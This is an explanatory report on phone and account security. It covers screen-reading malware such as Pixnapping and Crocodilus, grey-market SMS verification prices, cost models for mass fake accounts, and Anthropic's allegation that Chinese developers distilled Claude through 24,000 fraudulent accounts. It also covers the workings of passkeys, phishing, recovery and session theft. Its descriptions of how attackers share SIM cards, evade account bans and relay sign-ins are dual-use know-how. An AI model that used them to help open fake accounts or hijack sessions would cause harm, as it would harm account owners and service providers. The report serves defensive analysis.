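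On a Samsung Galaxy S25, measurement noise kept the researchers from recovering a code within 30 seconds. Most app codes change every 30 seconds, so on the three newer Pixels a thief would have about five seconds to use the code, or somewhat longer if the service also accepts the previous code. The thief also needs the password, and the victim must have opened the malicious app. Pixnapping reads only what the phone displays, so it can't extract a passkey's private key or the secret the authenticator uses to compute its codes.

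The researchers told Google about the flaw in February 2025, and Google rated it as high severity. A Google spokesperson told The Hacker News (*Pixnapping Android Flaw*, 2025) that a September patch had partly fixed it, that another would follow in December, and that Google had seen no criminal use. The researchers had meanwhile found a way around the September patch. Google's December security bulletin (Google, 2025), last revised in March 2026, doesn't list the flaw's reference number, CVE-2025-48561. Google may have released the fix elsewhere or under another number, but a phone with the December update isn't certain to be protected.

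App developers have no known way to defend against the attack themselves, according to InfoQ. The researchers want Android to restrict the timing measurements and to let sensitive apps block other apps from being layered over them.

### Six sign-in methods against three kinds of malware

The table assumes the attacker already has the password and the account has no weaker route in, such as account recovery by text message. Published attacks show that malware can steal texted codes and app codes. Most of the other entries are inferences from how each method works.

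| | Malware that reads messages and notifications | Malware that sees and operates the screen | Full control of the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texted code | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Code from an app | Safe | Stolen when displayed | Attacker can copy the secret and make new codes |
| Approval prompt | Usually safe | Malware can approve it | Attacker can approve it |
| Synced passkey | Safe | Can't be copied, but malware may be able to use it on the phone | Attacker can use it and may be able to copy it |
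| Separate security key | Safe | Can't be copied, but the owner may approve the wrong request | Can't be copied, but the owner may approve the wrong request |
| Session already signed in | Safe | Attacker can use it on the phone | Attacker can use it and often copy it |

**Texted codes** fail against all three. Malware with message permission receives them directly, malware that operates the screen can open the messaging app and read them, and an attacker with full control can do either.

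**App codes** survive malware that only reads messages, because they aren't sent in messages. Malware that reads the screen, such as Crocodilus, can steal them, but it needs a fresh code for each new sign-in. An attacker with full control of the phone can take the secret that it shares with the service. *Excavating Vulnerabilities Lurking in Multi-Factor Authentication Protocols* (2024) describes an earlier finding that six authenticator apps, including Google's and Microsoft's, stored this secret on the phone in readable form. The companies may have fixed this since, but an app must still hold the secret in memory when it computes a code. A thief with the secret can generate codes on another computer until the service replaces the secret, even if the owner removes the malware.

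**Approval prompts** contain no code for malware to read. But if the notification has an "approve" button, malware with notification access might be able to trigger it, because Android gives the malware the token that activates the button. Requiring the owner to unlock the phone first prevents this. Malware that controls the screen can open the prompt and tap "Yes" while the owner sees a black screen. A fingerprint check makes this much harder. A PIN helps less because the malware may have recorded it.

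Prompts can also mislead people whose phones have no malware. *Broken Access* (2026), a study of sign-in with screen readers, found that blind people using Google's prompts on iPhones could refuse an attacker's request, change their password as advised, and then approve the attacker's next request, thinking it was part of the password change.

**Synced passkeys** never appear on the screen, so malware that only reads messages or the screen can't see them. The phone uses a passkey only after the owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Malware that operates the screen could still start a sign-in and, if it knew the PIN, might complete it. The attacker would then have a session on the phone but not the key. An attacker with full control of the phone might get the key itself, because syncing requires it to be in a form that can leave the phone.

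**A separate security key** holds up best. Its private key can't leave the chip, so even an attacker with full control of the phone can't copy it. The owner must connect the key and touch it for each sign-in, so the attacker has to trick them into touching it for the wrong request. *Broken Access* calls this a cross-service attack, in which the victim approves a sign-in to one service while believing it is for another. Some of the screen readers it examined on computers made this easier. JAWS read the security window aloud without naming the service, while NVDA named the service, which prevented the attack. An attacker with full control of a phone could also mislead sighted users by changing what the screen shows, though each touch would still approve only one request.

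**Signed-in sessions** remain exposed however the owner signed in. Even if the engineer uses a security key every morning, malware that operates the phone's screen can open the developer's app while it is signed in, read old conversations and send requests to the restricted model. The developer would see requests from the right phone with a valid session token. Malware that only reads messages can't reach the session. Crocodilus operators already control financial apps this way, and SC Media describes them swiping, tapping and changing text remotely to complete transactions.

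An attacker with full control can usually copy the token and use it elsewhere. Some websites also store a cookie that lets a remembered device skip the second factor. *Simple But Not Secure* (2024) notes that malware in a browser can take every cookie, including these, whatever protective settings the website applied. An attacker with the password and such a cookie may not need a code.

If the engineer used a security key instead of texted codes, malware could no longer steal the credential, and the open session would be the main target. The developer can shorten sessions, ask for the key again before risky actions such as creating an API key, and block access to the restricted model from phones. If the engineer signs in only on a company laptop with a separate key, the phone holds no credential or session for malware to steal for that account.

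### What phone platforms do about it, and where that falls short

Google's store rules let an app request access to text messages only if it is the phone's main messaging app or fits a narrow exception. The rules don't cover apps that people install from elsewhere (sideloading), and SecurityWeek reports that SMS Stealer's operators mostly relied on persuading victims to sideload.

Android 15 hides one-time codes in notifications from most apps that have notification access, and stops sideloaded apps from getting that access. Khinda points out that apps from Google Play and other compliant stores can still get it. Store review doesn't catch all malware. In 2023 researchers found malware called Goldoson in 60 legitimate apps with over 100 million downloads in total. The apps' developers had included an infected advertising library.

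A fraudster can also talk a phone's owner through bypassing the remaining restrictions. *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025) examined stalkerware, apps that people install on someone else's phone to monitor them secretly. When Android tightened its rules, the makers of these apps told customers how to get round the new rules, and instructions for turning on accessibility services were among the most common. A fraudster can read the same steps to a victim over the phone. Google can't simply remove accessibility services, because disabled people depend on them.

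Google Play Protect is on by default on phones with Google's services. It scans for harmful apps and warns owners about those it recognises, including apps from outside the Play Store. Song and colleagues tested research systems, not Play Protect, but the miss rates show how hard new malware is to recognise.

Some banking apps check the phone for suspicious accessibility services. The FjordPhantom malware defeats these checks by running the real banking app inside a virtual environment it controls, where it can hide the malicious service from the app. *Virtualization-based Penetration Testing Study for Detecting Accessibility Abuse Vulnerabilities in Banking Apps* (Minn, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well banking apps in the region resist this attack. An AI company that added similar checks to its own app would face the same attack, and would also risk locking out blind customers,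 whose screen readers use accessibility services too.

In August 2025, Google announced that developers would have to verify their identity before certified Android phones would accept their apps in the normal way, even from outside Google Play. The requirement would start in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. It makes distributing thousands of disposable apps harder, since Google can block all the apps of a developer it has caught distributing malware, but a criminal can still register with a borrowed or bought identity.

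## Does a texted code stop people from opening fake accounts?

A texted code at sign-up shows only that the new customer can read texts sent to some phone number. Someone opening a fake account can pass that check with their own number, without a SIM swap, fake site or malware. The code can't help the service tell an account's owner from a thief, as it does at sign-in, because a new account has no owner yet.

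The check still helps because phone numbers cost more than email addresses. Someone who wants thousands of accounts must pay for more numbers, whereas a person opening one account can use the phone they already have. The code acts as a small fee on each new account, and it deters cheats only if that fee is large compared with what they can gain from the account.

### What a verification costs

Businesses on an open grey market sell these verifications. They hold large stocks of SIM cards or internet phone numbers and pass on the code when a buyer signs up to a service with one of the numbers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a verification for more than 500 online services and 197 countries.

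The researchers identified seventeen sellers and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, four of the ten supply the index's prices at any one time, and the others are backups. A script collects each seller's price and stock for each service in each country. The index averages the prices, giving more weight to larger stocks.

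Over the year to July 2025, the average price of a verification was $0.08 with a Russian number, $0.10 with a British one, $0.26 with an American one, $3.24 with an Australian one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring buyers to show photo identification. Prices also varied by service, averaging $0.10 for X, $0.12 for Amazon, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp across all countries.

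The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* lists OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, among the services covered, but gives no price for either. It puts the typical price of a verification for any service at about 50 cents, whereas Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* reported that throwaway numbers typically cost less than 30 cents.

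Japan's high prices protect only services that require Japanese numbers. Users of a messaging app can see each other's numbers, so a fraudster targeting one country needs a number from that country. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, while the researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. Other users can't see the number behind a chat assistant account, so a buyer can choose the cheapest country that the company accepts.

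The index records what sellers charge for a code, but a code doesn't always produce a working account. The Cambridge team's attempts to verify fake US Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. If the buyer paid for every attempt at the average US price, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first seller and at most $0.29 from the second. The researchers attributed much of the difference to the type of number. Many services block internet numbers, which often carry data that identifies them, but a number on an ordinary SIM card looks like any other customer's. A service may also close the account later, which the index doesn't measure.

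Some people use disposable numbers whose incoming texts appear on public websites. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that messages linked to fake accounts on such numbers had grown from thousands a year in 2018 to millions. Large services, banks and governments were still sending codes to these numbers.

### Why attackers don't pay the full price for each account

Even an accurate price for one verification can overstate what a large batch of accounts costs, because one phone number can often verify several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, modelled this for any system that makes newcomers show a resource such as a phone number in order to prevent one party from posing as many (a Sybil attack). For an attacker who wants g accounts, the cost is:

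cost = K × ⌈g/m⌉ + g × c

K is the price of a SIM card, m is the number of accounts it can support, and c covers everything the attacker must pay again for each account. The brackets mean that the number of SIM cards is rounded up to a whole number. The first account on a card costs K + c, and each further account costs only c until the card is full. A service that assumes one card per account estimates that g accounts cost the attacker g × (K + c), which can be up to m times too high.

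Maleki and colleagues applied the model to prices from a 2014 study of Google accounts by Thomas and colleagues, the only peer-reviewed source they knew of that reported all the inputs together. A single code, which verified one account, cost $0.14. A SIM card cost between $0.14 and $0.42 when bought in bulk. An email address and a person to solve the puzzle meant to block automated sign-ups together cost another $0.0057 per account. Phone numbers linked to five or more accounts were behind 58% of the abusive accounts, so Maleki's team assumed that each card supports five.

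An attacker who buys a separate code for each of 24,000 accounts pays 24,000 × ($0.14 + $0.0057), or about $3,497. If each SIM card can verify five accounts, the attacker needs 4,800 cards, which cost $672 at the lower SIM price and $2,016 at the higher one. Other costs add $137 in either case, for totals of about $809 and $2,153. A service that assumed one code per account would therefore overestimate the attacker's costs by a factor of 4.3 or 1.6, depending on the SIM price.

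Using one SIM card for several accounts saves money only when the card costs less than the codes it replaces. A 14-cent card saves money from the second account, and a 42-cent card from the fourth. At the time, the cheapest phone-verified Google accounts sold for 8.5 cents each, although a separate code and the other costs came to 14.6 cents. Sellers must have been sharing numbers or using something cheaper, such as the free internet phone numbers then available.

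The old prices make these totals a poor guide to what an attacker would pay today. Maleki and colleagues replaced the code price with the Cambridge index's averages for the US and the UK and found overestimates of 1.18 to 4.32 times, but the SIM prices and other costs still dated from 2013–2014. The researchers also modelled one service at a time. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, says that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, and sellers recover its cost on popular apps such as Facebook and then profit from the rest. If so, a seller can supply codes for an AI service with cards that other buyers have already paid for.

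### What an AI account is worth to a cheat

Some new AI accounts come with free credits worth far more than any of these checks cost, including a $0.26 code. In August 2026, The Hacker News reported on a service that the identity company Okta had investigated. The service sold access to Anthropic's models at 5% to 15% of the official price. Its advertisements said it did this by pooling accounts that had received free credits, such as the $100 that Amazon offers to new accounts on its AI platform.

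Cheats can also pool free allowances. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chat assistants and coding tools into programming interfaces for other software. On 304 of the 1,588 routes the researchers traced, the software could choose or rotate between accounts, so an operator with several accounts could use the free allowance of each. Each request comes from a properly signed-in account, but together the requests exceed what the provider allows one person. Of the 62 providers whose terms the researchers could examine, 35 restricted multiple accounts or repeated claims on free offers.

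People buy resold access because of location as well as price. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) points to researchers in places where AI companies don't offer their best models, and to students who can't afford them.

### Anthropic's account of 24,000 fraudulent accounts

The largest detailed allegation about fake AI accounts comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic said that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It accused them of distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid what it says these companies did, and it doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

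The table sets out Anthropic's claims about each company.

| | Exchanges | What the company sought | How Anthropic made the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Written-out reasoning, grades for training another model, and reworded answers to politically sensitive questions | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use and image understanding | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
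| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Request data, technical infrastructure and timings that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic says it also compared network addresses and, in some cases, heard from other companies that had seen the same actors. It caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

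According to Anthropic, the developers reached Claude through commercial resellers, which spread requests across large networks of fraudulent accounts on Anthropic's own interface and other companies' cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests to make the distillation harder to spot.

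Anthropic is confident about who was responsible, but its report includes no records that an outsider could check. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and uses the report to argue for US limits on chip exports, which it already supported. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul, in *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, relayed a later CNBC report that none of the three had replied to requests for comment, and neither had Alibaba, another Chinese company that Anthropic has accused. By September, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic was also claiming that Chinese developers had passed their own customers' prompts to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts and presented the answers as their own.

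Anthropic doesn't say how anyone opened the 24,000 accounts, or whether a texted code was among the checks, so the prices above can only suggest the scale of the expense. If each account had needed one $0.14 code and the other items in Maleki's example, the total would have been $3,497, or about a fiftieth of a cent per exchange. At Japan's average price, the codes would have cost about $118,000, still less than a cent per exchange. Neither sum would probably deter a company that is building a competing model.

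The number of accounts also matters less when each one can make many exchanges. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If that means fewer than a thousand, the accounts averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

### Caps on accounts per number

The simplest remedy for sharing is to limit how many accounts one phone number can verify, and services already do this. *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023) reports that when the researchers created test accounts, Google accepted a number for two accounts and Amazon for only one, even after they had removed the number from the first account. They also found a way to create a Google account without a phone number, which a limit per number would not prevent.

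The table applies Maleki's model to 24,000 accounts under different caps. The attacker can always buy single codes at $0.14 instead of SIM cards.

| Accounts allowed per number | SIM card at $0.14 | SIM card at $0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $809 | $2,153 |
| 4 | $977 | $2,657 |
| 3 | $1,257 | $3,497 |
| 2 | $1,817 | $3,497 |
| 1 | $3,497 | $3,497 |

A cap on accounts per phone number doesn't affect most customers, who want only one account, but it inconveniences families who share a phone and people who keep separate work and private accounts. It can more than quadruple an attacker's cost per account, but can't raise it above the price of the cheapest single verification.

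### SIM registration and laws against SIM farms

Governments can make phone numbers more expensive by requiring people to show identification when they buy a SIM card. Prices in Japan and Australia suggest that this works, although expensive SIM cards explain part of the difference. Registration can also fail. In January 2026, Thailand's telecoms regulator suspended 28,112 suspected "ghost SIMs", meaning unregistered or fraudulently used cards (The Nation, *NBTC shuts down over 28,000 'ghost SIM' cards*, 2026). Most of these numbers had made many calls in a short time, so the regulator was targeting scam callers more than fake accounts.

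Another target is the SIM farm, a rack of cards or phones that an operator controls remotely. TechRadar's *Investigation reveals 94 SIM farms targeting UK and US mobile carriers* reports that the security company Infrawatch found 94 of them in 17 countries, with connections to 35 phone companies. Infrawatch's founder said the UK was the only country to have outlawed them. Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, and by September 2025 sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers but still sold numbers from other countries.

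A country's law mainly affects the price of its own phone numbers. An AI company that serves the whole world can't accept only Japanese numbers, but it could ask for further checks on sign-ups with numbers from countries where verifications are very cheap. Those checks would also burden honest customers in those countries.

### Payment checks and smaller free offers

In Maleki's model, the attacker pays the full amount of any increase in c, because no two accounts can share it. A payment card can't be shared either if the service refuses cards that already back another account. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods among the accounts it linked to DeepSeek, which suggests that one payment method could back more than one account. If Anthropic had refused repeats, the operators would have needed more cards, but they might not have left shared payment methods as a clue.

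Criminals can get past card checks with stolen cards. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CNBC that some organisations create tens or hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts. Adevărul's account of the report describes underground markets that sell stolen card details and hijacked AI accounts, and Hou and colleagues mention people who obtain free trials with invalid payment methods. Card checks also shut out honest people who have no card, and Maleki and colleagues found that per-account costs affect everyone. In their example with the more expensive SIM card, reducing the overestimate from 1.6 to 1.2 in this way would more than double the cost of an honest customer's account.

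A company can also release a new account's credit, say $100, in small amounts as the customer builds up a record of normal use. Each fake account is then worth less on its first day, and the company has more time to notice a group of them, but honest newcomers have to wait for the full credit. A passport check for every customer would raise the attacker's costs further than either measure, but it would also put a greater burden on the company and its honest customers.

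### Detecting coordinated use

Anthropic responded mainly by looking for accounts that act together. It built systems to recognise patterns of distillation, such as hundreds of accounts sending large numbers of similar prompts, all aimed at one narrow skill. A single such prompt can look innocent. Other signs, according to Klein, are accounts that send thousands of questions when a normal user sends dozens, and a sudden burst of new accounts. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It has tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says people exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts.

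An attacker saves money by using one phone number for several accounts, but the shared number also lets a service group those accounts and investigate them together. A strict cap on accounts per number removes some of this evidence because the attacker has to use more numbers. A company might therefore do better to let a few accounts share a number and look more closely at those that do, especially if it can also link them in other ways, such as by payment method and timing.

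Fake accounts have usually obtained something by the time they are detected. Anthropic caught MiniMax before it released the model it was training, but still counted more than 13 million exchanges. Resellers make detection harder by mixing suspicious requests with ordinary ones. Blocking a mobile network address can also cut off honest people, because phone companies assign one address to many customers. Klein said that stopping the problem completely would be very hard, but slowing it down was worth the effort.

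## How do passkeys and security keys stop phishing, and where do they still fail?

A fake site can collect a one-time code and use it on the real site, because the code is not tied to either site's address. With a passkey, the user's device signs a short record that includes the site's address, so a fake site collects nothing that the real site would accept.

### Public-key signatures

To make digital signatures, a device generates two long numbers together, a private key and a public key. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages, and anyone can use the public key to check the signatures. Each signature is valid for only one message, so changing even a single character makes the check fail. In practice, knowing the public key doesn't help anyone forge a signature or work out the private key.

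A service that uses passkeys stores only the public key, which can't make signatures. With an authenticator app, the service stores the same secret as the phone, so a thief who copies its database may be able to compute the codes.

A passkey is a key pair for one account on one site. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, introduced passkeys in 2022, according to *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026). The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, sets the rules for browsers and websites in *Web Authentication* (2026), usually called WebAuthn.

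### Enrolment and sign-in

To add a passkey, the engineer first signs in to the developer's site by another method. The developer's server sends the browser a random number (the challenge), the site's domain name and an identifier for the account. The browser checks that the open page belongs to that domain, then passes the request to an authenticator, which can be the phone, a chip in the laptop or a security key. The engineer approves with a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN. The authenticator generates a new key pair for this site, keeps the private key, and returns the public key with an ID for the passkey.

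The server checks the reply and stores the public key with the engineer's account. It should refuse a passkey ID that another account already uses. W3C explains that otherwise an attacker who learned a victim's passkey ID and public key could register them under the attacker's own account. The victim might then sign in to that account without noticing and save private data there.

When the engineer next signs in, the server sends a new challenge and the authenticator signs the reply:

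signature = Sign(private key, A ‖ H(C))

The browser writes the record C, and the authenticator writes the record A. H is SHA-256, a standard function that condenses a record to 32 bytes, and the bars mean that the device joins the two parts end to end. The server checks the signature with the stored public key, and checks each item in both records.

| Item in the signed records | Who writes it | What the server checks |
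|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Browser, copying the server's number | It matches the number just sent, so an old signature is useless |
| Address of the open page | Browser | It is one of the developer's own addresses |
| Condensed form of the domain name | Authenticator | It matches the developer's domain |
| Mark that a user was present | Authenticator | Someone responded to this request |
| Mark that the device verified the user | Authenticator | The user gave a PIN or biometric, if the developer requires one |
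| Marks about copying | Authenticator | Whether the key can leave the device, and whether it has |
| Use counter | Authenticator | It has risen since the last sign-in |

If an authenticator keeps a counter, a count that hasn't risen may mean that someone has cloned the key, but a fault can also cause this. If the checks pass, the server issues a session token.

### A relay attack against a passkey

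Now suppose the engineer follows a link in a convincing email to a copy of the developer's sign-in page. The attacker's server starts signing in at the real site, receives a challenge and passes it to the fake page. To finish signing in, the attacker needs the engineer's passkey to sign that challenge.

If the fake page asks for a signature for the real domain, the browser finds that the domain doesn't match the page's address and refuses the request before it reaches the authenticator. If the page asks for a signature for its own domain, the engineer has no passkey for it. Even if the engineer agreed to create one, the developer's server would reject its signatures because it has never stored that passkey's public key.

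Even if a faulty browser let the request through, the signed record would contain the fake address and the server would reject it. The attacker couldn't correct the address, because any change to the record would invalidate the signature.

By this point the engineer has clicked the link, believed the page and tried to sign in, but the attacker still has nothing to sign in with, because there is no code to type or read out and the engineer can't override the browser's check.

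The defence depends on the browser correctly identifying the site it has reached. In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) deceived the browser in a test. They made the victim's browser trust a certificate the researchers controlled, then redirected traffic on the local network so that a copied site appeared under the real address. When the victim approved the request, the researchers got into the test account. But the attack required prior access to the victim's computer and a position on the same network, and they concluded that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true".

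A certificate that a trusted authority had wrongly issued would make such an attack easier, since the attacker wouldn't need to alter the browser. Temoshok and colleagues therefore consider channel binding more secure. It ties the signature to one encrypted connection, so an impostor can't forward it over another, even with a valid certificate for the real domain. US government identity cards work this way, while passkeys bind the signature only to the site's name.

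### Synced passkeys, built-in chips and separate keys

All passkeys resist relay phishing in the same way. They differ in where the private key is stored, which determines how someone could lose or steal it.

| | Synced passkey | Passkey in a phone's or laptop's chip | Separate security key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can software copy the private key? | Yes, through the sync service | No | No |
| If the owner loses the device | A new device can fetch the key from the cloud account | The key is gone | The key is gone |
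| If a thief has the device | The thief needs a PIN or biometric, if the service requires one | The same | The same |
| If a thief takes over the cloud account | The thief may get the keys | No effect on the key | No effect on the key |
| Highest NIST level | AAL2 | AAL3, if the chip meets the rules | AAL3, with a PIN or password |

Syncing keeps users from losing a passkey along with the device that holds it. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) lists this loss as a drawback of passkeys, but also claims that passkeys remove the need for credential recovery. That claim can't be right for an engineer whose only passkey was on a stolen laptop. Someone who uses a hardware key needs a second one, stored elsewhere, or a recovery process.

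The disadvantage of syncing is that it gives thieves another way in, through the cloud account. Temoshok and colleagues say that sync services must encrypt the keys and require sign-in equivalent to AAL2, which on a plain reading still allows a password and a texted code. A thief who diverted the engineer's texts could then get past the sync account's checks and use the synced passkey on the developer's site, even though that site doesn't accept texted codes. The guidelines recommend encrypting the keys with a secret that only the user controls. If the service does this, a thief who gets into the cloud account without the secret can't read the keys.

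Some sync services also let people share passkeys. NIST advises services open to the public to assume that any synced passkey may have more than one user. A contractor with access to a restricted model could give a friend a working copy of their passkey and keep the original. The contractor could also lend out a security key, but only one of them would have it at a time.

A company can't cancel an employee's passkeys everywhere at once, because each site keeps its own record of them. Temoshok and colleagues suggest having each employee sign in to other services through a single company account, so the company has fewer passkeys to remove after a theft.

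### Attestation

A developer that wants to accept only hardware keys can check two flags. One shows whether the passkey can be copied, and W3C's rules don't let this flag change after enrolment. The other shows whether the passkey has been copied yet. However, a service that relies on these flags is trusting the authenticator to report them accurately.

In a second experiment, Berladskyy and Aßmuth altered KeePassXC, a password manager that stores passkeys on the user's computer. Their version registered a key they already had as the victim's Google passkey, so they could sign in to the victim's account. An attacker would first have to install the altered program on the victim's computer, and the method works only on passkeys that software creates there.

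Attestation lets a server check what kind of device made a passkey. At enrolment, the authenticator signs its reply with a key certified by its manufacturer. The server checks the signature and compares the certificate with a list of manufacturers it trusts. An altered password manager can't produce a security key manufacturer's signature, so the server can refuse its passkey.

Some authenticators use self-attestation, in which the new passkey signs its own enrolment. This doesn't prove the make of the device. Others send no attestation at all. Attestation can also affect privacy, because a certificate that stayed the same across sites could identify a person. Apple avoids this by issuing a new certificate for each passkey.

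Attestation gives the service evidence that a key belongs at AAL3, but it doesn't raise a passkey's level. NIST recommends it for federal staff and contractors. It says public services should not reject passkeys that lack attestation, because few consumer devices support it and people turned away might go back to codes sent by text message. The developer of a restricted model could follow W3C's example of an employer that sends staff a security key with a passkey already on it and a temporary PIN separately.

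### Pressure to use a weaker method

Berladskyy and Aßmuth rated how hard it would be to attack an account that has a passkey. The ratings are their own judgement, and they tested only the attacks in the fourth and fifth rows.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade the user to sign in with a password instead | A fake page, and an account that still accepts a password | Easy |
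| Steal the password, then add the attacker's own passkey | The same | Easy |
| Hijack a sign-in that uses a QR code | A fake page and a device near the victim | Medium |
| Make a fake site appear under the real address | Access to the computer and control of its network traffic | Medium to hard |
| Replace the software that creates passkeys | Malware on the computer | Medium to hard |
| Intercept messages between the browser and the key | Malware on the computer | Hard |
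| Copy an existing private key | Malware or physical access | Hard or practically impossible |

The two easiest attacks that Berladskyy and Aßmuth describe need neither a compromised computer nor physical proximity, although they say every attack in their paper needs one or the other. These two attacks avoid the passkey. A fake page either leaves out the passkey option or shows an error, then asks for the password. An engineer who has seen real sign-in pages fail may find the error believable. The stolen password isn't enough if the account also requires the passkey as a second factor.

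An attacker who gets in can keep access by adding a new passkey. Changing the password doesn't remove that passkey, so the engineer or the developer must also check the list of registered keys. NIST requires users to sign in at the level the account already supports before they add a new authenticator. This rule would stop an attacker who had only a password from adding a passkey to an account that normally used two factors.

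Refusing weaker methods on accounts that have passkeys removes the easy attacks but makes recovery harder, because more people will lose their only way in.

### Recovery and help desks

NIST accepts recovery codes that the user saved earlier, or that the service sends to an address on file or to a trusted contact. A saved code must contain at least 64 random bits, too many to guess, and works only once. But the user has to type it, unlike a passkey, so a fake recovery page could collect it and pass it on.

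The guidelines also allow a service to design its own method, including a conversation with support staff, if it analyses the risk and documents the method. Attackers target these conversations because support staff can replace the credential. In a lawsuit filed in July 2025, the cleaning products company Clorox alleged that its contractor Cognizant had let a hacker in two years earlier. According to Clorox, the hacker phoned the help desk posing as an employee, and staff reset passwords and multi-factor authentication without checking who was calling. Cognizant disputed that it was to blame for the breach. A security key wouldn't have helped if the help desk could remove it from the account as easily.

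For accounts that can reach AAL3, Temoshok and colleagues require the service to send the recovery notice by post as well, but a letter arrives too late to stop a thief who needs access for only an afternoon. They also accept that recovery may involve long waits, so a developer could delay access for a day while it notifies the engineer. If it has only a few corporate customers, it could also require the engineer's manager to confirm the request in person, and give every engineer a second key so that resets are rare.

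### Approving an attacker's device

Users can also let an attacker in while using a real passkey on the real site. Some devices and programs, such as televisions and command-line tools, can't easily show a full sign-in page, so they show a short code that the user enters on the service's website from a phone or laptop. After the user signs in there, the service gives a session token to the device or program that showed the code.

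An attacker can request such a code for their own computer and send it to the victim with an invitation to join a meeting. The victim opens the real site, signs in with a passkey and enters the code. Every WebAuthn check succeeds because the site's address is right, but the session goes to the attacker's computer. Microsoft reported in February 2025 that a group it calls Storm-2372 had been targeting governments and other organisations this way since August 2024. An AI developer can turn this sign-in method off for a restricted model, or allow it only from devices that the customer's firm manages.

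The same confusion can arise when a user adds a passkey on a new device with a code from the service. NIST limits these codes to one use within ten minutes and forbids sending them by email. Temoshok and colleagues prefer a QR code from a session where the user is already signed in, because it usually contains the service's address, so the user is less likely to enter the code on a fake site.

A user can also sign in on a nearby computer by scanning a QR code with a phone that holds their passkey. The computer must pick up a short-range radio signal from the phone, so a distant phisher can't sign in by showing the victim a QR code from the attacker's own screen. Berladskyy and Aßmuth describe an attack by other researchers that works if the attacker has a device within Bluetooth range. The need for a nearby device makes the attack impractical against thousands of customers, but possible against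 one engineer whose office address is public.

### Session theft from a computer

Malware running on a computer can read the files and memory where browsers keep the cookies that hold session tokens. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, who work on Google's Chrome browser, conclude in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) that software alone can't reliably prevent this on any operating system. One malware family they name, LummaC2, takes existing cookies or waits for the user to sign in and collects the new ones. Thieves then bundle and sell the stolen access, according to Help Net Security's *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* (2026).

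In January 2023 CircleCI, which runs automated software builds for other firms, reported such a theft. Malware on an engineer's laptop had copied a session that the engineer had already opened with two-factor sign-in, so a security key wouldn't have prevented the theft. The thief used the session to impersonate the engineer and took customers' stored keys and tokens.

Device-bound sessions extend the idea of a passkey to the time after sign-in. When the session starts, a chip in the computer generates a key pair for it and the server records the public key. The server then issues short-lived cookies, and it requires proof that the browser can still use the private key before issuing a new one. A thief who copied a ten-minute cookie to another computer could use it for at most ten minutes, compared with up to a day for a cookie from an ordinary AAL2 session that follows NIST's recommendation.

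Google announced Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in April 2024 and designed the standard with Microsoft. In February 2026, *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026) announced plans to release the feature in Chrome. By April it was available to Chrome users on Windows, although Google's pages disagree about the version. Ackerman and colleagues say Chrome 146, while Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, says Chrome 145. In May, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) said the feature was on by default in Google Workspace, its office software for organisations.

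Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in session theft among protected sessions, but they give no figures, and Google is assessing its own product. The protection also has several gaps:

- Each website must add support to its servers, so updating Chrome doesn't protect the engineer's session with an AI developer that hasn't done so.
- The April announcement covers only Windows, with macOS to follow, and computers without a suitable chip have no protection yet.
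- When an engineer signs in through an employer's central account, the standard doesn't yet tie the resulting session at the developer to the device key that the employer's system checked.
- Malware that stays on the engineer's computer can still send requests through the open browser, because the chip is there to supply the proof.

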